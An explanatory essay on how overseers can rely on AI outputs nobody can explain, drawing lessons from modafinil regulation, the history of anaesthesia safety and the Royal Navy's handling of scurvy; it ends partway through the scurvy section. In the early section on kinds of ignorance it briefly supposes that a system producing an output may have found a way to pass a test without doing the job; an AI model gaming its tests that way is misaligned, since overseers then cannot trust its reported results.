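# Overseeing AI outputs that work for reasons no human can explain

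## What it means to accept something without knowing why it works

An unexplained output is a design, prediction or method that people have shown to work, although nobody can explain how it produces its effect or why it has the form it does. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce many of these, including weather forecasts, circuit layouts, mathematical proofs and methods for training other AI systems. The overseer is the person or body that decides whether to use them and must be able to stop using them. Deciding whether to use something nobody can explain is a problem older than computers, and medicine has had the most practice with it.

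Modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, is an ordinary example. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, approved it in 1998. The current label, Cephalon's *PROVIGIL (modafinil) tablets, for oral use, C-IV* (2022), contains the sentence "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." An earlier version, the FDA's *PROVIGIL (modafinil) Tablets* (2007), has the same statement with "precise" before "mechanism(s)". Researchers have some evidence about the mechanism, but not yet a complete explanation. In the test tube, modafinil blocks the reuptake of dopamine, a signalling chemical in the brain, and it fails to wake mice that lack the protein responsible for that reuptake. But haloperidol, a dopamine blocker that cancels the wakening effect of amphetamine in rats, does not affect modafinil's.

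The FDA had trials instead. In two nine-week studies, investigators randomly assigned 558 adults with narcolepsy to modafinil or a placebo, and neither the patients nor the staff knew who was taking which. The patients tried to stay awake in a series of sessions of up to 20 minutes. In the first study, those on the standard dose initially stayed awake for 5.8 minutes on average and gained 2.3 minutes, while those on placebo lost 0.7. Evaluators who knew only how ill each patient had been at the start judged that 64% of the standard-dose group had improved, compared with 37% of the placebo group. A trial counted as a success only if both measures improved. The benefit is real but fairly modest, since the average treated patient still dozed off after about eight minutes.

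The FDA approves drugs based on safety and effectiveness shown in trials, a requirement that owes much to the thalidomide disaster of around 1960. A drug's mechanism matters mainly for what the company must disclose. In *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016), the FDA instructs companies to say on the label if they do not know how a drug works, and forbids speculative claims about untested mechanisms. Most of that document is advice, but these two points restate binding regulations.

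### Three kinds of ignorance

"Nobody knows how it works" can describe three different situations, and they call for different precautions.

Ignorance of mechanism means not knowing why a thing works, as with modafinil. Ignorance of derivation means not knowing how the system that produced a thing arrived at it. For example, a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, can establish that an AI system's proof is sound, and a patient mathematician can read each line, yet nobody may be able to say how the system found it. Ignorance of the instance means not knowing the reason for a single result, such as why a program flagged a particular scan or why a drug harmed a particular patient. Modafinil is an example of this too. Investigators have measured its average effects well, but Cephalon states that no known factor predicts which patients will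 develop a serious rash.

A neural network that reads medical images usually involves all three. Its engineers know exactly how training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs match the labels on example images. They do not know what rule those numbers implement, why training produced that rule, or what determined the output for a particular patient.

Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. Thomas Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) adopts Kathleen Creel's scheme, which separates three things a person may not know: how a model functions as a whole, how its code implements it, and how a single run produced its result. Creel's scheme is for computer programs and doesn't obviously apply to drugs, so the broader division is more useful for comparing drugs with software.

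Different kinds of ignorance cause different problems. When people don't know the mechanism by which something works, it is hard to predict which change of conditions will make it fail. Not knowing how a product was derived is often harmless when people can inspect it directly, but much less so when the maker may have found a way to pass the test without doing the job. Not knowing why a system gave a particular answer matters most where every answer affects a particular person, who may want to contest it.

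### What an overseer can do instead of explaining

Five tools recur wherever people have managed without an explanation.

*Empirical validation* is evidence that a thing works and is safe, obtained by trying it and measuring the results, as in the narcolepsy trials of modafinil. *Staged rollout* means widening use in steps, each conditional on the results of the one before. For example, a hospital group might install a scan-reading program in one clinic and add a second only after six months without a serious miss. *Parallel running* means operating the new system beside the old one and comparing them before anyone relies on the new one. The program and the radiologists would both read every scan, but for the time being doctors would act only on the radiologists' findings. *Monitoring* means watching for failure or harm after use has begun, with the power to intervene. For modafinil, reports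 from ordinary practice revealed cases of angioedema, a dangerous swelling of the face and throat that nobody had seen in the drug's trials.

*Withdrawal* lets people act on the harm that monitoring finds. A regulator can take a drug off the market, and a doctor can stop it for a single patient. Cephalon tells doctors to stop modafinil at the first sign of a rash unless the drug is clearly not the cause, but adds that stopping may not prevent the rash from becoming life-threatening. Withdrawal reliably protects future patients, but it protects the current patient only if the harm is reversible.

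Three more terms help describe how a test can mislead. A *proxy measure* is something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome that matters (in medicine, a surrogate endpoint). Minutes awake in a quiet room are a proxy for getting safely through a working day, so it makes sense to ask for an overall clinical rating as well. A *held-out test* is kept hidden from the person or system optimising the design. For example, developers might lock away a thousand scans until training is over. Conditions are *out of distribution* when they differ from those in which a system was trained or tested. Grote cites a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that beat expert ophthalmologists in development but could not grade many of the images taken in a Thai hospital with poor lighting.

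*Optimisation pressure* is the tendency of a search for high scores to find whatever raises the score, including flaws in the test. Grote's example is a 2021 study in which Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the networks relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A held-out test does not protect against this if its scans come from the same hospitals, because they carry the same markers.

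### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a new treatment has done no visible harm in n patients. How common could the harm still be?

Let each patient suffer it independently with probability p. The chance that all n escape is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke, so set

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. That leaves

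p ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. So 3,000 clean trials leave room for a harm of 1 in 1,000. Getting the bound down to one in a million takes three million clean trials.

Cephalon reports safety data on more than 3,500 modafinil patients and no angioedema in the modafinil trials. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 1,170, which would mean about 860 cases in a million users. The later reports of angioedema therefore don't contradict the trials, which could not rule out rates up to that level.

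The same arithmetic applies to comparison groups, where people often forget it. In trials on children, for whom the FDA has not approved the drug, 13 of 1,585 who took modafinil had a rash bad enough to stop treatment, or about 0.8%. None of the 380 on placebo did. That sounds decisive until one computes 3/380, which is also about 0.8%. The placebo group was so small that its clean record, taken alone, barely rules out the same rate. (The case against the drug rests on more than this comparison: reports of the gravest skin reactions among its users exceed the background rate of one or two per million people a year.)

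The rule makes assumptions that tend to be less reliable for unexplained outputs. The trials have to resemble later use. One healthy volunteer developed paranoid delusions after taking repeated 600 mg doses of modafinil, three times the recommended amount, while short of sleep. Trials at 200 mg without harm, however many, are not evidence about that risk. The harm also has to appear within the trial. The controlled studies that established modafinil's effectiveness lasted four to twelve weeks, so they provide little evidence about an injury that takes two years to appear.

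How much a test shows also depends on whether its cases are independent. Three thousand scans from one camera test a program 3,000 times on that camera, but they provide only one data point on how its performance varies between cameras.

The rule of three is least reliable when a design has been optimised against the test. Suppose a search generates 1,000 candidate designs, each of which fails once in 100 uses, and tries them all on the same 300 cases. Each candidate has a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of passing every case, so around 50 will have perfect records. Someone who picks one of these and applies the rule will conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 1%. They would conclude the same if every candidate were somewhat worse, as long as one still passed every case. The bound assumes that the design was chosen before the test, so it means very little for a design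 chosen because of its results. Running the chosen design on fresh held-out cases solves this, because its luck in the first test doesn't affect the second.

### Whether a good record is enough

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine is right to rank demonstrated accuracy above explanation and that opaque AI systems should meet the same standard as other medical interventions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone could explain how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century without such an explanation. The stronger part of London's case concerns explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. Many women had the operation before trials showed that the theory was false. About nine in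 ten drugs that enter development are never approved, though presumably most of them began with a plausible explanation of why they should work.

The usual counterexample comes from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who studied models that predict death from pneumonia. The most accurate, a neural network, ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. They had died less often in the records because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to send home would have put them in serious danger. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it.

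London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under usual care, which was the question its data could answer. Nobody had validated it for deciding who needs care, and the remedy is to use each system only for the exact task on which someone has tested it. This is a good answer, but following it would have put patients at risk. A held-out test drawn from the same records would have confirmed the ranking, so exposing the error through testing would have taken a trial of the real decision. Looking inside the model was a less risky way to find the error.

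Jonathan Zittrain, a legal scholar, accepts taking a drug that works for unknown reasons, but worries about unexplained answers accumulating. Zittrain calls accepting an answer without knowing why it works "intellectual debt", which lasts until somebody works out the theory. Aspirin, for example, went unexplained from 1897 to 1995. Accumulation is a problem because testing each thing alone reveals little about how they behave together. Ten drugs make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If larger combinations matter too, the number to test roughly doubles with each added drug. Zittrain also argues that a theory gives people warning, because they notice when it stops fitting.

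Zittrain gives the example of a used book on fly genetics that the biologist Michael Eisen found on Amazon in 2011 for $1.7 million. One seller was setting its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, and the rival was setting its own at 1.27059 times the first seller's. Together, the two rules raised both prices by about 27% with every round of repricing, so three rounds doubled them. Each rule was easy to understand, so explaining each component separately does not prevent a bad interaction. But because the rules were simple, Eisen could diagnose the fault with a few days' prices and some multiplication, which would have been much harder with two opaque systems.

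Modafinil gives London's side a decent reply. Pharmacologists know which liver enzymes the drug speeds up, so they know which other medicines to worry about. In volunteers, modafinil treatment reduced total exposure to the sedative triazolam by 59% and to a contraceptive hormone by 18%, so Cephalon advises an additional or different method of contraception. Pharmacologists can identify these interactions without knowing why modafinil keeps people awake, but they do need a theory of how it affects the enzymes. A neural network may not have a part that can be understood separately like this, and Zittrain would raise that objection. His own proposal is modest. He wants a register of where unexplained answers are in use, and he wants owners to deposit hidden data and algorithms where scholars can study them, so that research goes first to the unexplained answers that are riskiest to rely on.

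Another objection concerns the patient's part in the decision. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Sune Holm (2023) contrasts the Validation View, on which proper testing is enough to justify a doctor in using an opaque output, with the Explanation View, on which the doctor must also have an account of why the system produced it. Holm borrows a case from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. She asks why this is better than the alternatives, and her doctor can only answer that the system is very accurate. Holm argues that this answer is not enough when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together, but allows that validation may suffice for other kinds of decisions.

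The best reply is that the available explanations may not be the real ones. Developers often attach a second program that highlights the parts of an image that mattered to the network. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several such tools in 2018, and, as Grote recounts, the highlighted regions often stayed the same when the researchers swapped the trained network for an untrained one with random settings. A picture like that doesn't tell a patient why the network reached its result. Holm answers that simplified models can still explain, as the ideal gas law does for real gases, and that it is too early to assume nobody will build explanation tools of that quality. That is fair in principle, but it doesn't give the woman's doctor anything to tell her today.

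Grote's own objection is that trial results carry over less reliably for a network than for a drug. If a drug trial's participants represent the relevant groups, doctors can often expect the drug's effect to carry over to ordinary practice. A network's accuracy may not hold at another hospital in the same city, with different cameras, patients or labelling habits. A developer can also retrain a network at any time, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same.

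The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because drug results don't always hold for new groups of patients either. In a six-week trial on 165 children with narcolepsy, modafinil showed no statistically significant advantage over placebo, though the trial was small and may have missed a real effect. But a doctor can see that a patient is a child, while nobody in the clinic can see which feature of the lighting a network depends on. London's answer is to test on varied data, map the conditions within which the model stays accurate, and keep auditing after deployment. By the same logic, a retrained model is a new product and needs a new trial. Grote doubts that medicine can gather enough data for this, given privacy rules, and favours networks with some readable components, but concedes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places.

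Part of this disagreement is factual, and history can help assess it. If London is right, the unexplained things that caused harm should turn out to have been poorly tested, with the wrong measure, on the wrong patients, or without monitoring afterwards. If Zittrain is right, some of the harm should have come from things that passed good tests individually. Holm's objection would remain even if the safety record were perfect, because it is about what a doctor owes a patient.

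## General anaesthesia: unexplained since 1846 and made safe by watching each patient

General anaesthesia is a reversible unconsciousness that doctors produce with drugs so that a patient can have surgery without feeling or remembering it. William Morton, a dentist, gave the first successful public demonstration on 16 October 1846, using ether vapour on a surgical patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. More than 300 million people a year now have a general anaesthetic, according to *Windows to Consciousness* (2025), a review of research on how the drugs act. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but doctors have made anaesthesia very safe. This took them more than a century, and one well-funded attempt to explain deaths under anaesthesia misled many of them.

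### A benefit anyone could see

Surgeons adopted ether with no prior trial and no gradual rollout. Within months the practice had reached Europe and beyond, as Gravenstein (1999) recounts in *Let No Patient be Harmed by Anesthesia*. Surgeons could see without statistics that ether worked, because patients who would have screamed and struggled lay still. In November 1847 James Young Simpson, an Edinburgh obstetrician, introduced chloroform, which worked faster than ether, needed only a cloth to give, and spread just as quickly.

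Such a large and immediate benefit is good evidence that a drug works, but it doesn't show whether the drug causes rare harm. If chloroform killed 1 patient in 2,000, a surgeon who used it 500 times had a 78% chance of never seeing a death.

Deaths began early, and *The Times* reported one after ether in March 1847. On 28 January 1848 Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old English girl, inhaled chloroform from a cloth so that a surgeon could remove a toenail. Her arm went rigid after half a minute, she kicked as the operation began, and she was dead about two minutes after she started inhaling. *Anesthesia*, a list of early deaths that a medical journal printed in 1852, includes an apparently healthy 35-year-old in Cincinnati who inhaled chloroform for about a minute to have a tooth out. A woman in Boulogne died almost at once after 15 or 20 drops. Deaths after such small doses, in such minor operations,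 did not look like ordinary poisoning.

Thomas Wakley, a London surgeon, compared ether and chloroform on about 100 animals in 1848 and concluded that chloroform was more dangerous. He was right, but his evidence was poor. *An Anglocentric History of Anaesthetics and Analgesics* reports that 11 of 32 animals died under ether and 30 of 67 under chloroform, a gap that chance could easily produce. Wakley also divided the species unevenly between the drugs, giving ether to only one of 18 dogs.

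### Measuring the dose and counting the dead

John Snow, a London physician, thought that patients died because the chloroform vapour reached them too strong and too fast. A cloth gives little control over either, because chloroform evaporates more quickly in a warm room and the strength of the mixture also depends on how close the cloth is and how deeply the patient breathes. Snow measured how much vapour air can hold at different temperatures and built inhalers that limited the strength. His animal experiments suggested that air with 4 or 5% chloroform stopped breathing well before it stopped the heart, which gave a doctor time to react, while 8 or 10% could stop the heart directly.

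In 1862 Joseph Clover, another London anaesthetist, introduced an apparatus that supplied patients with premixed air and chloroform from a large bag. By 1871 he had given 13,000 anaesthetics without a death. The rule of three puts his patients' risk of death below about 1 in 4,300, though the total probably includes cases that used milder agents than chloroform. Both men knew how much chloroform their patients were getting, and this was more useful than an explanation of how it produced unconsciousness, which neither had.

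Few other doctors had such control, or even knew their own results. In the 1860s the physician Benjamin Ward Richardson went through the records of several hospitals and, as Richardson recalled in *Chloroform Fatalities* (1895), found 17,000 administrations without a death. Then deaths began to appear, and the overall rate came to 1 in 2,500. If the risk had been 1 in 2,500 all along, the chance of no deaths in the first 17,000 administrations would have been about 1 in 900. There must have been another reason, and poor reporting is a good candidate. Jacob, in *The Chloroform Death-Bill for Twelve Months* (1881), wrote that there were doubtless many deaths "which it is convenient and possible to say nothing about".

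Most London surgeons were content with a handbook's estimate of chloroform deaths, 1 in 17,000, according to a letter from a Dr Andrews printed in *Ratio of Deaths from Chloroform* (1867). One surgeon told him that taking chloroform was safer than riding in a railway carriage. More systematic counting found a higher death rate. In one year's German figures in the *Report of the Collective Investigation Committee on Anæsthesia* (1895), 17 patients died in 32,723 uses of chloroform, or about 1 in 1,900. All other anaesthetics combined, including ether, accounted for 3 deaths in 19,123 uses.

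Jacob reported that by 1876 most large British hospitals had switched to ether for everyone except infants and the elderly. But this was a change of habit that no overseer enforced, and doctors still recorded 25 chloroform deaths in the year before Jacob wrote, three of them in patients who were having a finger or toe dressed.

### The Hyderabad Commissions

People who gave chloroform wanted to know whether it killed by stopping the breathing or the heart, because the answer determined what to watch. In 1864 a committee of the Royal Medical and Chirurgical Society in London concluded that chloroform depresses the heart. Edward Lawrie, a British army surgeon who ran the medical school in Hyderabad, disagreed. He had studied under the Edinburgh surgeon James Syme, who taught that chloroform was safe as long as someone watched the patient's breathing closely enough.

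At Lawrie's suggestion, the government of the Nizam, Hyderabad's ruler, appointed a commission in 1888. Its members experimented on 141 dogs, chloroforming some slowly and others with concentrated vapour. They concluded that chloroform could not kill while breathing continued, and that the heart did not fail suddenly (*The Hyderabad Commission on the Action of Chloroform*, 1889).

Few doctors elsewhere accepted this, so the Nizam's government offered £1,000 for a second commission with a member chosen by *The Lancet*. The journal sent Thomas Lauder Brunton, a London pharmacologist who had believed that chloroform could stop the heart. The second commission met in 1889 and used 430 animals, according to *The "Lancet" and the Hyderabad Commissions on Chloroform* (1897). These included monkeys and dogs, sick and healthy animals, and some that had just eaten a large meal. The commissioners got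 the same result, and Brunton changed his mind.

*Chloroform Anæsthesia* quotes Lawrie as writing in 1898 that in Hyderabad "the heart is ignored, and we have no deaths". He blamed the deaths in England on anaesthetists who worried about the heart. The journal's editors replied that English anaesthetists watched the breathing as carefully as he did, and suspected that the dose mattered more.

Physiologists in Britain and America soon contradicted the commissions. *Some Points in the Ether-Chloroform Controversy* describes several experiments in which chloroform strongly depressed the heart, including work by Hobart Hare, an American whom the Nizam himself had commissioned. In 1911 the London physician Goodman Levy offered a better explanation of the sudden deaths. He found that in cats under light chloroform, adrenaline could set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main chambers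 quiver instead of pumping. A frightened patient releases adrenaline, and a patient who has just begun to inhale is only lightly anaesthetised. This fits the pattern of deaths well. Richardson's *Administration of Anæsthetics* (1895) lists 48 anaesthetic deaths in a single year, of which 42 involved chloroform alone and 37 came before the surgeon had started. The list from 1852 describes Greener as "greatly afraid" of the chloroform, though historians still argue about what killed her.

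The commissioners had probably studied a different kind of death. Many of their animals died of overdose, and in a moderate overdose the breathing does tend to fail first, as Snow had found. Frightened people in the first minute of a light anaesthetic were out of distribution for these experiments, and going from 141 animals to 430 did not change that. The commissioners' advice to watch the breathing helped prevent overdoses, but they did harm by telling doctors that the other kind of death did not happen. Alex John London's warning about confident but false explanations applies here, although this explanation rested on hundreds of experiments. With Levy's account, by contrast, doctors knew to avoid light or interrupted chloroform, and injections of adrenaline with it.

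### From counting deaths to watching patients

Henry Beecher and Donald Todd of Harvard made the first large modern count of anaesthetic deaths. *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery* (1954) covered 599,548 patients anaesthetised at ten university hospitals between 1948 and 1952. Beecher and Todd examined all 7,977 deaths and assigned each a primary cause. About 1 patient in 75 died, mostly of the disease that had brought them to hospital. Anaesthesia accounted for 1 death in every 1,560 patients, or about 380 deaths in the study. For 1952, Beecher and Todd put deaths from anaesthesia at 2.4 times those from polio, which was getting far more public money and attention.

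The count also shows how a large set of records can mislead. De Boer and Carlos (2018) recount in *New Drug Developments for Neuromuscular Blockade and Reversal* that patients who received muscle relaxants, which paralyse the body so that surgeons can operate with the patient under a lighter anaesthetic, died six times as often as the others. The drugs may have been poisonous, staff may have failed to help paralysed patients, who cannot breathe unaided, or doctors may have given relaxants to patients facing riskier operations. Beecher and Todd's comparison could not separate these explanations. According to Cullen (1964), in *Halothane*, some surgeons and anaesthetists reacted by banning relaxants. The profession as a whole kept them and learned to manage the paralysis, partly by reversing it with a second drug at the end of the operation.

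Lawsuits did more than research to bring about the monitoring standards of the 1980s. John Eichhorn, who chaired the committee that wrote Harvard's rules, describes how the standards came about in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (2020). Anaesthetists made up 3% of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for more than 12% of malpractice payouts. The hospitals adopted mandatory minimum standards in 1985, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted a national version in October 1986.

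The first national rule required a qualified person to stay in the room throughout, because some anaesthetists still left patients on a ventilator while they took a break. The other rules covered oxygen, breathing, circulation and temperature. Anaesthetists had to use an analyser that measures the oxygen in the gas supply and an alarm that sounds if the ventilator becomes disconnected. They had to display the heart's electrical activity continuously and take the blood pressure at least every five minutes. At first the society only encouraged the use of a pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining light through the skin, but it made the device compulsory in 1989. It chose to call the rules "standards" because an anaesthetist who ignored a standard and injured someone would almost certainly lose in court.

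### How much credit monitoring deserves

Deaths from anaesthesia have fallen a great deal since Beecher and Todd, but the size of the fall depends on how such deaths are defined. The Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists (ANZCA) publishes one of the longest-running series of figures. Its *Anaesthesia Related Mortality in Australia 1994-1996* attributes 135 deaths wholly or partly to anaesthesia in about 8.5 million procedures, or 1 in 63,000, which is a fortieth of Beecher and Todd's rate. For 2012 to 2014, its *Safety of Anaesthesia* reports just under three deaths a year per million inhabitants. Given Australia's population and 11.4 million anaesthetics, that is again very roughly 1 in 60,000.

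*Perianesthetic death* covered 46,378 anaesthetics over ten years at a Japanese university hospital. It found no death due to anaesthesia alone, but ten to which anaesthesia had contributed, or about 1 in 4,600. On that figure, the improvement since the 1950s is only threefold. Hospitals now operate on older and sicker people, which makes any improvement more impressive, and national totals may miss deaths or include many minor procedures. The death rate has fallen, but no single estimate of how much deserves great weight.

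The main evidence for the Harvard standards is Eichhorn's analysis of about a million relatively healthy patients between 1976 and 1988. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, an American evidence review by Islam and Auerbach, gives the details. Eichhorn found 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia and judged eight of them preventable, because the patient had not received enough oxygen or ventilation. Only one accident came after mid-1985, in roughly the last quarter of the period, where two or three would be expected if the accident rate had not changed. The difference was not statistically significant.

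Eichhorn also points to insurance premiums, which fell by 66% for Harvard's anaesthetists between 1986 and 1991. Because insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, this is decent evidence that expensive accidents became rarer, though it doesn't show why they did.

The best experiment was a Danish trial, reported in 1993 by J. T. Moller and colleagues, that randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have a pulse oximeter or not. Staff diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often in the oximeter group, and fewer patients in that group showed signs that the heart was short of blood (12 against 26). But complications after surgery were no less common with the oximeter (10% against 9.4%), and equal numbers in the two groups died in hospital. Four in five of the anaesthetists said they felt more secure with the device.

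Cochrane's *Does monitoring oxygen level with a pulse oximeter during and after surgery* (2014), from an organisation that reviews medical trials, adds four much smaller trials and finds no evidence that oximetry improves outcomes. Its reviewers considered the trials large enough to have shown a reduction in complications, which seems fair, but they were too small to show a reduction in deaths. If anaesthesia kills 1 patient in 10,000, about one patient in the Danish control group would have died of it, and a perfect device could have saved only that patient. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate would need nearly a million patients. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* makes the same criticism of all the oximetry trials.

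The Danish trial also tested only one device. Patients in both groups had a trained person watching them, so the result isn't evidence against the first rule of the American standards. All five trials in Cochrane's review took place in rich countries with good care, where an oximeter makes less difference.

Equipment, drugs and training also improved over the same decades. Gravenstein describes fittings that stop anyone attaching the wrong gas cylinder and controls that prevent a mixture with too little oxygen, both of which work even if nobody is paying attention. In ANZCA's *Safety of Anaesthesia 2018 to 2020 report released* (2024), none of the reported deaths most clearly due to anaesthesia came from a failure to manage the airway, a kind of accident that had helped to prompt the American standards. ANZCA credits training and modern airway tools for this. Most of the deaths in that group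 involved severe allergic reactions or stomach contents entering the lungs, which monitoring can reveal but not prevent.

The Danish trial established that monitoring finds problems earlier, and monitoring has probably prevented some cases of the kind of rare disaster that Eichhorn studied. Nobody can say how much of the fall in deaths it explains, and the chance to find out has largely gone because few doctors would now agree to leave a control group unmonitored.

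### What researchers know about how anaesthetics act

Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently noticed that the more readily a substance dissolves in fat, the stronger an anaesthetic it is. For decades researchers took this as evidence that anaesthetics work by disturbing the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics can act directly on a pure protein with no membrane present. Researchers then turned to proteins, especially the GABA-A receptor, through which nerve cells inhibit one another. Textbooks and papers now routinely call propofol, the standard injected anaesthetic, a "GABAergic" drug.

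Kale, Goldstein and Pandit (2026), in *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?*, tested that label against 310 laboratory studies. They compared the concentrations at which each drug has half its maximum effect on each target, where a lower number means greater potency. For propofol, the figure is 5.44 micromolar at the most common GABA-A receptor, 4.19 at an ion channel called HCN1 and 3.13 at one type of nicotinic receptor, which normally responds to the signalling chemical acetylcholine. Most of the other drugs also act on many targets at similar concentrations. Propofol's differences are too small to show that a nicotinic receptor is its main target, and Kale and colleagues concede that a weak effect on one target may matter more than a strong effect on another. But the figures undermine the idea that propofol has one dominant target.

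Researchers have other evidence that several targets contribute. Mice without HCN1 need 47% more of a drug to lose consciousness, but they still lose it, and no single genetic change has made an animal immune to anaesthetics. The drug MK801 very selectively blocks one proposed target, the NMDA receptor, but does not anaesthetise rodents. Some anaesthetics activate certain targets that others inhibit, so those targets alone cannot explain an effect that all the drugs share.

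A further proposed test of the single-target theory is to mix anaesthetics. If two drugs compete at the one target that matters, the mixture should anaesthetise less well than the more effective drug alone. Halothane and isoflurane compete at a potassium channel called TASK, but in whole animals their effects simply add up, which counts against TASK being that target. In people, propofol and ketamine together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects. This leaves HCN1 as a possible target, though ketamine's stimulating effects on the brain could also explain the result.

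*General anesthetic modulation of a pentameric ligand-gated ion channel explored with simulations* (2026) still treats one family of ion channels, each made of five parts, as the main target of general anaesthetics. Its disagreement with accounts that reject a main target is partly about labels, since GABA-A and nicotinic receptors both belong to this family, though HCN1 and the NMDA receptor do not.

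Other researchers study brain circuits and ask how chemically different drugs disrupt the same communication between regions. Even a complete list of the drugs' targets would not answer that question. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) proposes, more speculatively, that anaesthetics disturb quantum effects in the scaffolding inside nerve cells. Researchers are still publishing proposals this different, which suggests how unsettled the subject is.

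### How anaesthetists manage without the answer

Anaesthetists can work without knowing the mechanism because of how the drugs behave. An injected anaesthetic takes effect in well under a minute, so the anaesthetist learns almost at once whether the dose suits the patient and can adjust it throughout the operation. When the supply stops, the effect wears off, and a machine can breathe for the patient in the meantime. A trained person also attends every patient from start to finish, an expensive arrangement that few other technologies have.

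Watching a patient protects them only if the harm, like the benefit, appears quickly and can be reversed. Chloroform on a cloth worked within a minute and wore off, and a doctor was usually standing beside the patient. But if the chloroform sent the heart into fibrillation, the doctor could not reverse it, because defibrillators did not yet exist. Anaesthesia became safer as doctors learned to control the dose and to detect trouble while they could still reverse it.

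Anaesthetists also understood how the drugs could cause harm. Nobody can say exactly how propofol makes a patient unconscious, but anaesthetists know that it can stop breathing and lower blood pressure, and that a brain without oxygen is damaged within minutes. The Harvard committee therefore knew what to measure.

Watching the patient in the operating theatre cannot catch a harm that appears only months later, as thalidomide's did. Anaesthetics themselves may not wear off as completely as doctors long assumed. *Astrocytic GABAergic signaling in perioperative neurocognitive disorders* (2026) describes animal experiments in which a single dose of etomidate, another injected anaesthetic, increased the number of certain GABA-A receptors on the surface of nerve cells for at least a week. The animals' memory also suffered, and blocking those receptors corrected the problem. Some patients, particularly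 older ones, have trouble with memory and thinking after surgery, but researchers disagree about how much this matters clinically.

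## Scurvy: a working cure lost because nobody knew why it worked

Scurvy is a disease caused by too little vitamin C in the diet. The gums swell and turn purple, the teeth loosen, the limbs swell and blacken, and without treatment the person dies. Fresh food usually contains enough vitamin C, so the worst outbreaks happened on long voyages. On one ship in Lord Anson's squadron, which sailed round the world in the 1740s, at least 380 of 510 men died of scurvy, as Ulrich Tröhler reports in *James Lind and Scurvy* (2003).

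An anaesthetist learns almost at once whether a drug is working, but a sailor who stops getting vitamin C seems well for months. Partly because of this delay, the Royal Navy replaced an effective cure with an ineffective one and took decades to find out.

### Twelve sailors and six treatments

Sailors had known for centuries that citrus fruit helped against scurvy. *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (1953), by the biochemist Harriette Chick, describes four English ships that sailed for the East Indies in 1600. The crew of one had lemon juice every day and stayed healthy, while 105 men on the other three died of scurvy. But many other remedies also had supporters.

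James Lind, a naval surgeon, compared six scurvy remedies aboard HMS *Salisbury* in May 1747. As he explains in *A Treatise on Scurvy* (1753), he chose 12 patients whose cases were as similar as he could find and kept them in the same part of the ship on the same diet. Two men drank a quart of cider a day. Other pairs took elixir of vitriol (a medicine based on sulphuric acid), vinegar, seawater, or a paste of garlic, mustard seed and resins. The last pair ate two oranges and a lemon each day.

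The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the men eating it was fit for duty, and the other was well enough to nurse the remaining patients. The cider drinkers improved a little over two weeks. Elixir of vitriol cleaned the men's mouths but had no other benefit, and the other three treatments made no noticeable difference.

Lind tested each treatment on only two men, and he gave the seawater to two of the sickest. But the fruit worked quickly and dramatically, and earlier experience also suggested that it worked. The trial also made it unlikely that the fruit worked just by being acidic, since vinegar and elixir of vitriol are both acids and neither cured anyone.

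Chick credits Lind with recognising that scurvy came from a deficiency in the diet, which seems generous. *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002) argues that Lind thought scurvy was a disease of faulty digestion and that it continued to baffle him.

### Why the navy waited until 1795

The year after Lind's book appeared, the navy's medical board rejected a proposal to supply sailors with fruit juice. Tröhler thinks this was less foolish than it looks, because the board was receiving a flood of suggestions about scurvy, and citrus was one old remedy among many.

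Lind also weakened his own case. Fresh fruit rots, so he told readers to heat the juice just below boiling for several hours until it became a syrup. He promised in his treatise that this would preserve the "virtues" of twelve dozen lemons or oranges in a quart bottle for years. Lind never tested the syrup, according to Maciej Cegłowski's essay *Scott and Scurvy* (Idle Words, 2010). Heat destroys much of the vitamin C in juice, and the people who tried the syrup saw little benefit.

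One of them was Captain James Cook, who took both the syrup and malt, which was brewed into a sweet drink called wort, on his voyage of 1772 to 1775. He lost no one to scurvy. Cook had a low opinion of the syrup and recommended the wort, which was much cheaper. The board adopted malt. But Cook had also collected fresh vegetables and fruit whenever he landed, and these probably protected his crew.

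Opinion shifted as naval doctors collected figures from whole fleets during the American War of Independence. In 1794 HMS *Suffolk* made a 23-week voyage to Madras with lemon juice in the crew's daily grog, and nobody developed scurvy. The next year Gilbert Blane, a physician who had joined the board, persuaded the Admiralty to issue lemon juice generally. The standard ration was an ounce a day after the first two weeks at sea.

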